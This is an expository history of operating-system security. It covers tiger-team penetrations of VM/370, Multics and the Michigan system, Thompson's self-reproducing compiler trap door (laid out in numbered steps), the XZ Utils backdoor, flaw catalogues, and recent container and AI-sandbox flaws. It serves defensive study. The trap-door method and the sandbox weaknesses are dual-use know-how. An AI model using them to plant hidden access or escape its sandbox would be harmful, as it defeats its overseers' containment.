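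IBM's VM/370 ought to have been a harder target, because it gives each user a "virtual machine", a simulation of an entire computer, so users share much less than on an ordinary time-sharing system. Saltzer mentions that Laszlo Belady's group at IBM was analysing CP-67, the forerunner of VM/370, to learn what holes might remain in a system whose basic purpose was to keep users completely separate. Donovan and Madnick (1975), in *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity*, discussed the security that VM/370's three layers of software could provide, compared with the usual two. They accepted that no major software system had yet withstood a determined attack.

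By then SDC had attacked VM/370, in a project whose final report was dated October 1973. *Penetrating an Operating System* (Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips, 1976), a study of the system's weaknesses, appeared in the IBM journal more than two years later.

The weaknesses Weissman describes from this work mostly involve input and output. On the IBM 370, a separate processor called a channel runs its own short program to move data between memory and devices such as disks. Users could write channel programs that changed while they were running, and the hardware did not confine these programs as it confined ordinary ones. VM/370 inspected each channel program before running it, but attackers could defeat the inspection with what Weissman calls "puns", code that looked harmless when inspected but did something different when the channel ran it. Input and output is a likely weak point in a design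 like this because the simulated computers still have to share real disks and memory.

Weissman also cites the VM/370 studies for the most famous example of beading. The attack combined a feature for debugging programs, a hardware fault in how one instruction reported errors, and a chance for the user's program to regain control before that instruction finished. Each was harmless alone, so a reviewer who considered them one at a time could reasonably have dismissed all three, but together they let a user overwrite the supervisor's map of memory and take over the machine.

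### Twelve students at Michigan

The Michigan Terminal System ran on a single large computer at the University of Michigan. It had about 25,000 accounts and often served more than 250 people at once. The university's computing centre invited a graduate class to attack it, and Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues reported the results in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (1980).

The twelve students had one semester. They had used the system for years and taken a course on operating system design, but they had no training in security, so they adopted SDC's method. Staff spent the first few weeks teaching them how the system worked, and gave them all the documentation and program listings. Giving them the code was reasonable because the system's designers intended it to be secure against someone who had read all of it. The students' main goal was to read or change files without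 permission, and their secondary goal was to crash the system or stop other people from using it.

The students found that almost everything in the control structure depended on a block of memory that the system kept for each user's job. The block recorded who the user was, what privileges they had and how much computer time they had used. Until recently, its only protection had been that few people knew how it worked. Programmers at Wayne State University, which ran the same system, had then written software that hid the block whenever a user's own program was running. But this software kept its own settings in the block, so anyone who could write to the block could switch the protection off and go on to take control of the whole machine. The students called this a "total" penetration.

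This also showed the students that they could ignore the input and output code. Attackers had often succeeded through input and output, as they did on VM/370, but users of the Michigan system could reach that code only through system routines, and anyone in a position to exploit it would already have broken the main protection. The students instead looked for more ways to write to the block.

They found several flaws. In some system routines, an address supplied by the user could change between the check and the use, which was the fault Forsdick and Reed had looked for in Multics. Weissman calls such mistakes "time-of-check-to-time-of-use" flaws. The VM/370 inspection problem was closely related, although different people had built the three systems. Other routines kept their own working addresses in memory that the user could alter. An attacker could change those addresses to redirect the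 system's writes, or to make the system run the attacker's program with system privileges.

The part of the system that managed files withstood every direct attack, but someone who could write to the block could still get at the files by changing their recorded identity to that of the files' owner. The students also found ways to get free computer time, some passwords in memory that every user could read, and a fault that let a user crash the system.

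Hebbard and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the system "compares favorably" with similar ones and gave its users excellent security. They reasoned that an intensive effort had found only a few critical flaws, and that only someone who knew the system's internals in detail could have exploited one. The computing centre repaired all the reported flaws.

They also wrote that the team found flaws at an increasing rate until its time ran out, which makes the favourable verdict hard to accept as it stands. The rising rate suggests that the students were still learning and would have found more in another semester, whereas a falling rate might have meant they were running out of flaws they could find. Their comparison with other systems also has a weak basis, since the same team had not attacked any of those systems and they did not record how many hours the work took. The comparison could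 still be correct. Two people from SDC had found twenty flaws in OS/VS2 in a day, while the Michigan students spent months on a handful of critical ones, but the SDC pair had far more experience.

### Did the tiger teams always win?

All of these exercises succeeded. Walker said the teams got into every commercial system they attempted, a claim that also covers unpublished exercises. Anderson had also known of no failures, and Schell doubted that more than a few of the controls then in use had kept a team out.

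None of the sources that said "every" attempt succeeded gave the number of attempts, which could have been ten or several hundred. The ten best-described cases are the attacks on two generations of Multics hardware, Schell's five other exercises, OS/VS2, VM/370 and Michigan. If these were a random sample, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, because a team with that rate would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

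The ten cases are neither a random sample nor independent of each other. Schell took part in seven of them. SDC carried out or contributed to two more, and the Michigan students used SDC's method. The detailed public evidence therefore reflects the skill and interests of two groups, although Saltzer listed six organisations that ran penetration exercises, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory.

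Failed attempts may have gone unreported, because a team that spends six months and finds nothing has little to write about, and its sponsor may prefer not to mention it. But if a commercial system had withstood a tiger team, its manufacturer would probably have advertised the result, having a strong reason to do so. Honeywell even advertised a certification that Multics never received. This argument doesn't apply to systems the government built for itself, where a good result might have stayed classified.

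Secrecy also makes the successes hard to check. Weissman expected teams to keep their results strictly confidential, to protect both the manufacturer and its customers. He lists SDC's original VM/370 report as proprietary or classified, along with its studies of a Univac operating system and of Fujitsu. Schell gives no dates or working hours for the GCOS exercises, and names only one of the three installations. The National Bureau of Standards, the US government's standards agency, left many details of specific flaws out of its 1976 report on operating system security, partly because some of the flaws had no reasonable repair. Publishing them was a real danger, since one of the Michigan flaws leaked while the students were still working. But without such details, outsiders usually can't tell whether "penetrated" meant taking complete control of a machine or only seeing one file.

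The Bureau was more cautious than Walker. It thought that an experienced programmer who had spent a long time with a system and knew its internals in great detail could break "most" current systems. Schell thought the task was easier and reported that even junior professionals had consistently succeeded. The Michigan exercise fits both descriptions, because the students were beginners at security but had years of experience as users, the complete listings, and lectures from the people who maintained the code.

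The choice of targets could have biased the success rate in either direction. Saltzer observed that teams usually ran exercises to refute premature claims that a system was secure, and Schell's teams examined computers proposed for protecting sensitive data. If the attackers picked systems because they doubted such claims, their success rate would be higher than the average for all systems. But these were also the systems whose owners had the most confidence in them, and some had already been extensively repaired. A system that nobody claimed was secure is unlikely to have done better. This second effect seems larger, so the choice of targets probably doesn't explain how often the attackers succeeded. The results cover only large general-purpose operating systems, however, because nobody had yet tested a small security kernel in the same way.

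Winning was also easy. A team won if it found one serious flaw anywhere in a very large program, and Weissman's typical exercise found at least fifty. An unbroken run of wins is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether a system was fairly good or very bad. How much time and help each team needed is more informative than whether it won.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, because the attackers can produce a file they were not supposed to see. It also gives a rough upper limit on the work factor. If twelve students with the program listings can take over a system in a semester, an attacker with the same knowledge and help should need no more effort than that.

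A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Proving by testing that no program could break a system would require running every possible program, and Schell remarked that the sun would burn out first. GCOS machines used 36-bit words, so there are 2¹⁰⁸ possible three-word programs. Running a trillion of them every second would take about ten trillion years, and the sun has about five billion years left.

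A real team tries only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks, and its members' particular experience shapes which ones they choose. In Schell's experience, new attackers tend to find new holes, even after earlier teams have found all they could.

If that is usual, many flaws remain after any one exercise. Suppose two teams working independently each find 20 flaws. If 10 appear on both lists, each team has found about half of what the other found, which suggests a total of roughly 40. If only 2 appear on both, the estimate rises to 200. Even these estimates are likely to be too low, because flaws that are easy to find increase the overlap, and the lists provide no information about flaws that neither team could find.

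Weissman agreed that a test cannot show a system is free of flaws, but he still saw some value in a system's resistance to attack. An exercise can reasonably bound the knowledge and experience an intruder would need, and the owner can then try to keep people with that much knowledge away from the machine. This helps when the owner controls who uses the system and what they know, but it helps less against a foreign intelligence service, which can hire people as good as the testers and give them more time.

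The two men disagreed more sharply about repairs. Schell considered it a poor use of money to penetrate a system and patch it, because an enemy needs only one hole that the designer missed, and because the patches are often faulty themselves. He thought flaws usually come from capable people making mistakes on hard problems, and whoever writes the repair faces the same problem and may make another mistake. Weissman agreed that patching holes one at a time was a losing strategy, but he thought products improve through successive repairs. He also thought his own method was better than patching alone because it involved looking for the general cause of each flaw.

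Generalising from a flaw lets a team remove a whole family of mistakes at once, as with the faulty IBM macro, but the evidence from large systems favours Schell. Testers easily penetrated both the hardened GCOS and the extensively repaired system in Anderson's report. Neither case shows whether the repairers had looked for general causes or only fixed the flaws on a list, so both are stronger evidence against ordinary patching than against Weissman's method.

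Schell compared the confidence people place in untested or unbroken systems with Germany's trust in its Enigma cipher machine during the Second World War. The Germans knew of no way to read the messages and took this as evidence that nobody could, while the British were reading them. Schell thought the Air Force had in one sense been fortunate that its computers were so easy to break into, because few people could mistake them for secure. He expected the danger to grow once systems improved enough for a tiger team to fail, because officials would then find it plausible that the system was safe. By the early 1990s, Weissman could report that systems built to the government's higher security standards had far fewer flaws than ordinary ones, but still had some.

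## Planted trap doors and the compiler attack

Tiger teams mostly looked for other people's mistakes, but an intruder who has broken in can also plant a trap door, hidden code that gives the intruder access when it receives a secret input. The trap door still works after the owners repair the flaw that let the intruder in. If the intruder broke into the computer on which the maker develops the system, the maker may ship the trap door to every customer.

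Karger and Schell expected professional spies to prefer planting trap doors. During the Multics exercise, they planted their own code to learn whether Honeywell's quality assurance would catch it and whether it would reach customers.

### Two changes to Multics

The team put the first trap door into the version of Multics that ran on the 645. This took 18 hours of work, about 7% of the hours in the whole exercise, and $80 of computer time. The trap door worked only if a caller supplied the right 72-bit key. Trying every key at a million a second would take about 150 million years, so neither an ordinary user nor a tester would set it off by chance. The team removed it before it could reach other sites. Honeywell was phasing out the 645, and the team tested distribution on its successor instead.

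The team made the second change on the 6180 development system at MIT, in the routine that sets a segment's ring brackets. These numbers specify which protection rings may read, change or run the segment. A user who could set them freely could give a program the privileges of ring 0. The change was harmless, but altering one instruction would have made it malicious. Honeywell then distributed it with the rest of the software, and the team confirmed that it had reached the 6180 in the Pentagon's basement.

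The 1974 report hinted at this second change, but nobody found it until about a year after publication. According to Karger and Schell, it was discovered during an intensive security audit at General Motors, which ran Multics in Detroit, because the routine returned an odd error.

Harry Quackenboss, who worked at General Motors on Honeywell's support team, gives a slightly different account on Multicians, a website about the system's history. He says a Multics developer telephoned, asked him to try a command, and then told him about the patch. As he remembers it, the patch falsely reported that it had changed the ring brackets. The two accounts could both be true if the auditors had already told the developers about the odd result, but this isn't in either account. In both, the change was in the General Motors system and did no damage.

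Fred Zemmin, another member of the support team, recalls that a published article about the bug alarmed managers at General Motors. They calmed down when the team explained that General Motors used the compiled files it was given and never built the core of Multics from the source code. This should not have reassured them, because Karger and Schell describe their trap doors as patches to the compiled files. A customer who used those files received the patch and could have removed it by recompiling clean source.

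Van Vleck writes in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that nobody ever discovered a back door in any 6180. He had helped to design Multics and had administered the MIT system, so his statement carries some weight, but it is true only if a disarmed trap door doesn't count as a back door. Karger and Schell seem to use the words in the same way, since they write that they left no trap doors behind, although the disarmed one was still in place a year after their report. For several years, people contacted Karger and Schell after unexplained crashes at the MIT site, in case a hidden trap door was responsible.

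The 645 trap door showed that a small team could, with little effort, hide code that only a key would activate, and the 6180 change showed that a manufacturer would ship code it had not approved. Nobody combined the two by sending a working, key-activated trap door through Honeywell's quality assurance. It would probably have had a better chance than the harmless change, which was exposed by the error it returned, because a key-activated trap door can behave normally until it receives the key.

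One shipment by one manufacturer is limited evidence, and nothing suggests that Honeywell's testers were looking for sabotage. Karger and Schell found more evidence in "Easter eggs", jokes that programmers hide in commercial products and that users trigger with an unlikely sequence of commands. They write that in most cases managers had not authorised the Easter eggs. These unauthorised ones passed the maker's testing anyway, and they differ from trap doors mainly in the programmer's intentions.

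### How a compiler can preserve a trap door

A patch to compiled files exists only in the machine code that the processor runs. Recompiling clean source code replaces that machine code and so removes the patch. For this reason, the Air Force's contract for the Pentagon's Multics required Honeywell to deliver all the source code. Van Vleck adds that the Air Force could then, at least in theory, have inspected every line.

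Karger and Schell explained in 1974 how this defence could fail. If an attacker had changed the source code too, recompiling would install the trap door. A careful reader of the operating system's source might notice that change, but no one reading it would notice a trap door that the compiler added during translation.

Suppose an attacker wants a secret way past a computer's login program and briefly controls the machine where the compiler's developers work. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so the developers use the current copy of the compiler to build the next one. The attack then goes like this:

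1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source code. Under the first rule, the compiler inserts a trap door whenever it compiles the login program. Under the second, it inserts both rules whenever it compiles its own source code.
2. The attacker compiles the altered source and installs the result as the official compiler.
3. The attacker puts the original source code back.
4. The developers later recompile the compiler from this clean source. The installed copy applies the second rule, so the new compiler also contains both rules.
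5. Someone compiles the clean source code of the login program and gets a login program with a trap door.

After the third step, no source file contains any trace of the attack, so a reviewer who reads every line of the login program and the compiler will not find it. Recompiling everything would remove an ordinary patch, but here it puts the trap door back.

The second rule requires the hidden code to insert itself. It can do this without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Thompson (1984) began *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, with the technique that makes this possible, a program that prints its own source code. Such a program stores the text of its working part as data and prints that text twice, once as stored data and once as the working part. It can also carry any amount of other material, such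 as a trap door.

Thompson then gave a harmless example of a compiler that contains something its source code does not. In C, a backslash followed by the letter n means "start a new line", which the computer represents by a particular number. The source code of Thompson's C compiler did not give this number and instead defined the symbol in terms of itself. This would have been circular without an existing compiler, but the developers had one that already contained the number and passed it on to the next copy.

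To add a symbol for the vertical tab to a compiler, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then replace the number with the new symbol. The source no longer contains the 11, but every later compiler built from the resulting compiler still does. A hidden trap door can persist in the same way.

### From the Air Force report to Unix

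Ken Thompson, who had created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Laboratories, built a compiler trap door of the kind Karger and Schell had only described. It altered the Unix login program to accept a fixed password as well as the user's own, so he could log in as anyone.

Thompson's lecture credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" about Multics and asked readers for a better reference. Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report, and he corrected the citation when *Unix Review* reprinted the lecture in 1989. A web reprint of the lecture as an "ACM Classic" still cites the unknown document.

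Thompson tried the attack on colleagues, though his lecture does not mention it. Ritchie had already said so in an online discussion in November 1982. *Need trojan horse info* (Plotnick, 1983) reproduces that discussion from the archives. According to Ritchie, the idea came from a report on Multics vulnerabilities, and the altered compiler lasted several months on another system at Bell Laboratories. He promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained it, but added that the US National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time and "there was considerable temptation".

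Ritchie thought a working example had taken considerable labour. In 2023 Thompson gave the code to Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) writes that he was surprised to find only 99 lines and a 20-line script. He dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, because it doesn't work on the version of Unix released in June 1974 and its files are dated June 1975. The Air Force report also came out in June 1974, so Thompson turned a passage in it into a working attack within about a year.

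The victims were the Programmer's Workbench group, who ran Unix at another Bell Laboratories site. The participants disagree about how much this group found out. John Mashey, who used one of its systems, wrote in 1982 that the clue was a name in the compiled program that appeared nowhere in the source code. He doubted anyone would have understood what had happened if Thompson had not left his files lying around on the research machine. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembered that a bug in his hidden code made the compiler grow by one byte each time the group recompiled it. The group experimented until they broke the self-copying part, and he was not sure they ever realised what it was.

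We can't settle this from memories recorded decades later, and Mashey's account was the earlier one. Neither man describes anyone finding the attack by reading source code. In both accounts, someone noticed the result of Thompson's carelessness, which was a visible name in one and a larger compiler in the other. Cox says that in every version of the story, the altered compiler never spread beyond this group.

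Thompson concluded from his program that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He said he could have targeted an assembler, a loader or even the processor's microcode instead, and that such an attack becomes harder to detect at each lower level.

His example supports the narrower conclusion that reading source code can't show what a compiled program does if nobody has checked the compiler. The hidden rules are still in the compiled compiler, and someone who examines that file may find them, as Mashey's group seems to have done. The attack is also fragile, because Thompson's code looked for particular lines in the compiler's source, and a developer who happened to rewrite those lines would have stopped it from copying itself. Mashey recalled that the rapid changes in C helped Thompson. An old compiler could seldom compile the newest source, so each group had to take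 the compiled compiler from Ritchie as well.

### Ways to check a compiler

Karger and Schell say that the compiler trap door prompted a rule in the Orange Book, the US government's standard for rating secure systems. By their account, the highest rating, class A1, required the developer to build new versions from source with a compiler under strict configuration control, meaning that the developer recorded and approved every change to it.

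For class A1, the Department of Defense's *Orange Book Appendices* require a developer to protect the master copies of "all material used to generate" the security-enforcing part of the system. This presumably includes the compiler, though the requirements do not mention compilers by name. The developer must also strictly control the tools used to compare each new version of the security-enforcing part with the previous one, to make sure that the code contains only the intended changes.

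These rules make it harder to tamper with a compiler that was clean when the controls began. They don't help if someone had already altered it, or if the people who run the controls are dishonest. The comparison has the same limit, because it won't reveal a trap door that is in both last year's version and this year's.

Diverse double-compiling can check a compiler that may already be compromised. Its main account is Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In the abstract, Wheeler calls earlier countermeasures "grossly inadequate".

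The method needs the suspect compiler, its source code, and a second, independently written compiler. The tester first compiles the source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler that the suspect compiler could not have altered. Its machine code looks quite different from the suspect compiler's because a different program produced it, but both are translations of the same source code, so they should behave identically.

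The tester then compiles the suspect's source code twice more, once with the new compiler and once with the suspect. Two programs that behave identically produce the same output from the same input, so the two files should match bit for bit. If the suspect inserts a trap door when it compiles itself, and the new compiler does not, the files will differ.

Cox points out that the tester doesn't need to know in advance which of the two original compilers to trust. If the files match, either both compilers are clean or both contain the same trap door. The latter is unlikely when separate groups wrote them. The second compiler can also be small and very slow, as long as it compiles the suspect's source code correctly, so it is practical to write one for this test that people can check by hand.

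A match shows only that the compiled compiler corresponds to its source code, which is less than Wheeler's title may suggest. Someone still has to read the source and check it for trap doors. The tester also has to trust the program that compares the files and the machine that runs the test.

A mismatch can have an innocent cause, because compilers often put irrelevant details such as the date, user name or folder name into the files they produce. When Cox tested Thompson's code, two compilers differed only because each contained the name of its own source file. The method therefore needs reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same compiled file. Developers have had to do a lot of work to achieve this on modern systems.

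Another approach is to avoid depending on an old compiled compiler of unknown history. Go's compiler never has to compile itself. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, which is written in C, use it to build version 1.5, use that to build 1.6, and continue to the present. An attacker who planned far enough ahead could still have altered the C compiler that begins the chain, so Cox's conclusion that the chain rules out trap doors that exist only in compiled code is slightly too strong. But different people can start from different C compilers and compare their results, so the attacker would have to alter all of them in the same way.

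The people behind bootstrappable builds try to reduce what users must accept without checking. They start from a compiled program small enough to inspect by hand, use it to build a slightly more capable tool, and repeat this until they have a modern compiler. A commenter on *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* cites Guix, a software distribution that starts from a 357-byte program, and names Thompson's lecture as one of its motivations. The commenter adds that the process also needs Guile, a much larger piece of software. Anyone who runs the process must also trust the processor, where Thompson thought a trap door would be almost impossible to detect.

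### The XZ Utils trap door

Few attackers need anything as elaborate as Thompson's program. Cox observed in October 2023 that almost nobody checks whether the compiled programs they install match the published source, and that programmers routinely download and run code written by strangers. Five months later, an engineer discovered a trap door in XZ Utils, a free file-compression package that most Linux systems include.

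Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for about two years and had become a maintainer who could publish new versions. Two versions released in early 2024 contained a trap door that could reach OpenSSH, the program that handles remote logins on most Linux servers. It let the holder of a secret cryptographic key run commands on an affected machine, while the login service looked normal to everyone else.

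Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found a trap door by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024. By then the affected versions had reached mainly the test editions of Linux distributions, and the distributors quickly withdrew them.

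The attacker hid most of the code in what looked like test data, and put the instructions that activated it only in the released package, not in the public repository where other programmers read the source. Comparing the two would have revealed the extra instructions, but people rarely did this. Diverse double-compiling would not have helped, because none of the compilers involved had been tampered with. Reproducible builds alone would not have helped either, because anyone who rebuilt the released package would have got the same trap door.

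The project published a clean version in May 2024. Some distributors had connected OpenSSH indirectly to XZ Utils for the sake of one feature. In July the OpenSSH developers added a replacement for that feature, which made the connection unnecessary. These changes closed the route that this attacker used, but a patient stranger can still earn the right to publish software that millions of machines will install.

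### Why testers miss code that waits for a key

By 2002, quality assurance tests and authorised attacks were among the most common reasons for calling a system secure enough. Karger and Schell cited a proposal by officials in Broward County, Florida, to test computerised voting by letting students try to hack a mock election. They called such methods "utterly useless" for detecting the kind of weakness a professional attacker would most want, malicious code that responds only to a key the testers don't know.

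This is a stronger objection than the usual one, that a team may overlook a flaw. Sending in more teams helps find ordinary mistakes, but if a trap door is guarded by a 72-bit key, a hundred teams who can only use the system have practically the same chance of finding it as one. They could repair every accidental flaw and still leave the trap door working, which might even help its planter by removing everyone else's way in.

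Karger and Schell accepted that penetration testing can identify some vulnerabilities for repair, and Karger was working for an IBM group that carried it out.

"Utterly useless" is also too harsh for a team that examines the compiled code, because the instructions that check for the key must be somewhere in it. For its middle and higher ratings, the Orange Book requires a team that thoroughly understands the system to analyse the design documents, the source code and the compiled code. This is a huge task on a large system, because compiled code is much harder to read than source code.

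A design review cannot find this kind of trap door, because the planter doesn't change the design. A source code audit can find one in the source, but not one that a compiler inserts or that someone patches into the compiled files. Thompson made the same point about mathematical proofs that stop at the source code.

The General Motors auditors, Mashey's group and Freund all noticed something the planter had not meant anyone to see, such as an odd error, a stray name or a slow login. The known cases therefore include only trap doors whose planters made a mistake or, like Karger and Schell, later described what they had done. We can't tell from this biased sample how many others went unnoticed. Cox thinks that if such attacks were common, far more would have gone wrong by now, given how carelessly people install software. That is some evidence against widespread sabotage for profit, which victims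 would eventually notice, but weaker evidence about spies, who may keep a trap door for years without using it.

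## Catalogues of flaws and the stage at which they entered

A design review can't find a trap door that someone adds to the code, but most known flaws are honest mistakes, and some of those are in the design. The value of a review depends partly on how many flaws are in the design. Estimating that number requires collecting flaws and working out the stage at which each entered: design, implementation, later change, or configuration and operation. Researchers began collecting flaws in the 1970s, mostly for other purposes.

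### Three collections from the 1970s

The MIT list of Multics holes was a working document for the people repairing the system. Saltzer and Hunt listed problems reported to them that they had verified and that MIT's standard system still contained. They described repaired holes in separate notes. Revision 6 has 24 entries, two of which cover general concerns rather than specific holes. Saltzer sent labelled copies to 19 people and asked them not to reproduce the list, so that MIT could make repairs on a schedule rather than in a rush.

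In his covering letter, Saltzer called the holes "relatively simple implementation goofs or localized design slip-ups", but he did not say how many were of each kind. Some are easy to classify. Anyone with permission to send a user mail could also read and delete that user's mail, which a reviewer could have noticed from the design alone. People who dialled in were also sometimes connected to someone else's session. Saltzer and Hunt thought the design was sound in that case and blamed a timing mistake in the code.

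The RISOS project (Research in Secured Operating Systems) at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory compared several systems in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems* (Abbott, Chin and colleagues, 1976), which the National Bureau of Standards published with many details left out. The project studied IBM's OS/MVT and Univac's 1100 Series system because the federal government used them more than any other large systems. It added TENEX, a time-sharing system for the PDP-10 computer, because its designers had considered security and someone had already analysed it in detail.

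Abbott and colleagues distinguished between a correct design, a correct interpretation of that design, and a correct implementation. They warned that a system could be wrong in all three respects and still appear satisfactory. However, they sorted flaws by type rather than by stage. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues wrote in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) that the report by Abbott and colleagues describes 17 actual flaws in reasonable detail.

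The Protection Analysis project, at the University of Southern California, had a much larger collection. Landwehr and colleagues report that it recorded more than 100 errors that could let someone penetrate a system, drawn from the three RISOS systems plus GCOS, Multics and Unix. The researchers wanted to find patterns that a computer could search for. They started with ten categories, reorganised them into four, and believed they had a very successful way of finding errors, but it was hard to automate. They published some examples but never the whole database, which no longer existed by 1990, so nobody can now sort the full set by stage of entry.

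### Mistakes that recur

The RISOS team noticed that programmers at different companies were making the same mistakes, and defined seven categories of them.

- **Incomplete parameter validation.** The system doesn't fully check what a user's program passes to it. For example, a program submits a chain of input and output commands, and the system checks only the first. The flaw in the Multics argument validator was of this type.
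- **Inconsistent parameter validation.** Each part of the system checks its input properly, but the parts follow different rules. Suppose the routine that grants access to a file accepts a user name containing a blank, while the routines that change or remove access treat the blank as an error. The owner can then share the file with that user but can never take the permission back.
- **Asynchronous validation.** This category includes the time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws that turned up in Multics and at Michigan. In IBM's OS/360, the system read a file's name, checked the user's password for that file, and then read the name again to open it. A user could arrange for a different name to replace the first one in the meantime, and so open a file without knowing its password.

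The other four categories are private data left where users can read it, weak checks of identity or authority, limits that users can exceed, and other logic errors.

We can't tell from a flaw's type whether a design review could have caught it. Landwehr and colleagues attribute the OS/360 flaw to the design. They describe one of the Michigan flaws as the same kind of problem but attribute it to the source code, though they mark that attribution with a question mark.

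### Counting flaws by stage

Landwehr and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory collected 50 flaws from published sources. They wanted flaws that could cause more than superficial damage and were described in enough detail for a reader to understand the attack. They chose fairly old cases, partly to avoid helping attackers. For each flaw, they recorded how and when it entered the system and which part of the system it was in.

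| Stage of entry | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements, specification or design | 22 | 44% | A Unix service ran programs for remote users and believed whatever user number came with the request |
| Source code | 15 | 30% | A Unix program did not check the length of its input, so a long line could overwrite other data |
| Object code (compiled code) | 1 | 2% | Thompson's compiler trap door |
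| Maintenance | 3 | 6% | The field modification that disabled a permission check on the Honeywell 645 |
| Operation | 9 | 18% | Viruses and other malicious programs, mostly on personal computers |

Even a design review that found every flaw in the design would have caught only 22 of these 50 flaws (44%). The other 28 entered later, and the design documents would not have shown them.

One of the 28 concerns the way Multics read punched cards. Anyone could submit a deck of cards and have its contents appear in another user's directory, where that user might run them by accident. One of the designers told Landwehr and colleagues that the original, safer design put the cards in a protected directory and sent the recipient a message. The programmer left this out, perhaps because it seemed too complicated, so a reviewer reading the original design would have been right to approve it. Saltzer and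 Hunt list what appears to be the same hole, still open in 1974, and suggest notifying the recipient by some means such as mail.

A flaw in VMS, an operating system from the Digital Equipment Corporation, entered later still, in a release issued after government evaluators had closely examined the system and given it a security rating. The release added a way for authorised staff to change the file that recorded every user's privileges. If an unauthorised user tried this, the system refused but sometimes left the file open, so the user could alter it and eventually take over the machine.

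### How much weight the 44% can bear

Landwehr and colleagues warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from their counts, because they had not selected the flaws at random. About a third of the flaws come from Unix, which many people had examined and written about. Even with a random sample of 50, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 58%.

The way people looked for flaws probably affected the count too. Thirteen of the 50 flaws come from attempts to break Multics, the Michigan system, VM/370, a Burroughs machine and a Univac, and eight of those 13 were design flaws. The sample is too small to prove much, but Weissman's method would tend to produce this result, since it seldom turned up plain coding errors.

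The nine "operation" cases also distort the percentage. All are malicious programs, and eight ran on personal computers with no real barrier between programs. Excluding the nine raises the design share to 22 of 41, or 54%. None of the nine involves an administrator choosing an unsafe setting, so the sample provides almost no information about how often that happens.

Assigning a flaw to a stage often required guesswork, because Landwehr and colleagues seldom had the original specification. They marked six of the 22 design flaws and two of the 15 source code flaws as uncertain. The design share would fall to 32% if all six belonged elsewhere, and rise to 48% if both uncertain source code flaws were really design flaws. When they could not confirm that a visible mistake in the source code came from the specification, they generally classified it as a source code flaw, which may have made the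 design share too low.

Real reviewers also miss design flaws. The Multics designers considered whether it was safe to move the signaller out of ring 0 and wrongly decided that it was. If reviewers had caught two-thirds of the design flaws in this sample, they would have found about 15 of its 50 flaws, or 30%. Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a repair. Landwehr and colleagues mention an early operating system that ran code from users' memory with full privileges. By the time anyone recognised the danger, a repair would have broken other software, so the flaw stayed.

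Design review can prevent flaws as well as detect them. Landwehr and colleagues note that coding mistakes often result from poorly defined interfaces, and that a system with a lot of trusted software is likely to contain more flaws. A reviewer who insisted on clearer interfaces and less privileged code might therefore have prevented some of the 15 source code flaws without reading the code. Although a reviewer could have found at most 44% of the flaws in the finished designs, a better design might have avoided more.

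### Containers and virtual machines

Modern isolation software mostly uses virtual machines, as VM/370 did, or containers. A program called a hypervisor controls the virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and other resources, but shares the core of the host's operating system, the kernel. Developers use both to build AI sandboxes.

Many flaws in this software seem to enter after the design stage, as they did in older systems. But recent studies sort flaws by cause or effect rather than by stage of entry, so there is no modern figure to compare with the 44%.

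The most direct comparison is *Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which lists 47 published flaws, dated 2017 to 2026, that could let a container misdirect a privileged host program to files outside the container. Twenty-two are time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws. In the other 25, the host program doesn't properly check a file path that the container controls, a flaw the RISOS team would have called incomplete parameter validation. *Bulkhead* covers only flaws involving file paths, so these proportions don't apply to container flaws in general. Still, programmers are repeating mistakes the RISOS team described 50 years ago, including in products for running AI agents, which account for eight of the 47 flaws.

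These flaws are hard to classify as design flaws or coding flaws. The host and its containers share one file system layer in the kernel, which doesn't distinguish the host's files from a container's. Every tool that handles a container's files therefore has to enforce the boundary itself. A reviewer who understood this could have predicted that some tools would get it wrong, but not which ones. To identify them, Fan and colleagues examined the code of 82 projects with an automated system built on language models, and found 20 new flaws in 18 of the projects. Researchers have proposed a kernel redesign that would address the common cause, but mainline Linux has not adopted it.

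Repairs still introduce flaws. The developers of runc, a widely used program for starting containers, fixed a timing flaw catalogued in 2019, then accidentally reintroduced it in 2021 while repairing a different flaw. Nobody disclosed its return until 2023.

Virtual machines share less with the host, but they still must simulate devices such as disks and network cards. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026) describes V-Shuttle, an automated tool that tests these simulated devices with large numbers of generated requests. It found 35 previously unknown flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, two common programs for running virtual machines. Input/output was also the weak point of VM/370.

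Settings and updates matter more in the recent studies than in Landwehr's sample. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) cites an analysis of Docker, a popular container system, that traced most vulnerabilities in container images (the packaged files from which containers start) to outdated software.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running AI-written code, each built on a separate "engine" that does the isolating, and found similar problems. A review of the engines' designs would not have revealed them. As of May 2026, Arrakis had used the same version of its engine for at least 471 days, during which the engine's developers had issued 12 newer releases, including repairs for two serious flaws. The default version for people running E2B on their own machines had not changed for 399 days. Daytona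 used a fixed setting that switched off some of its engine's normal protections, and operators could not restore them without changing the product's code.

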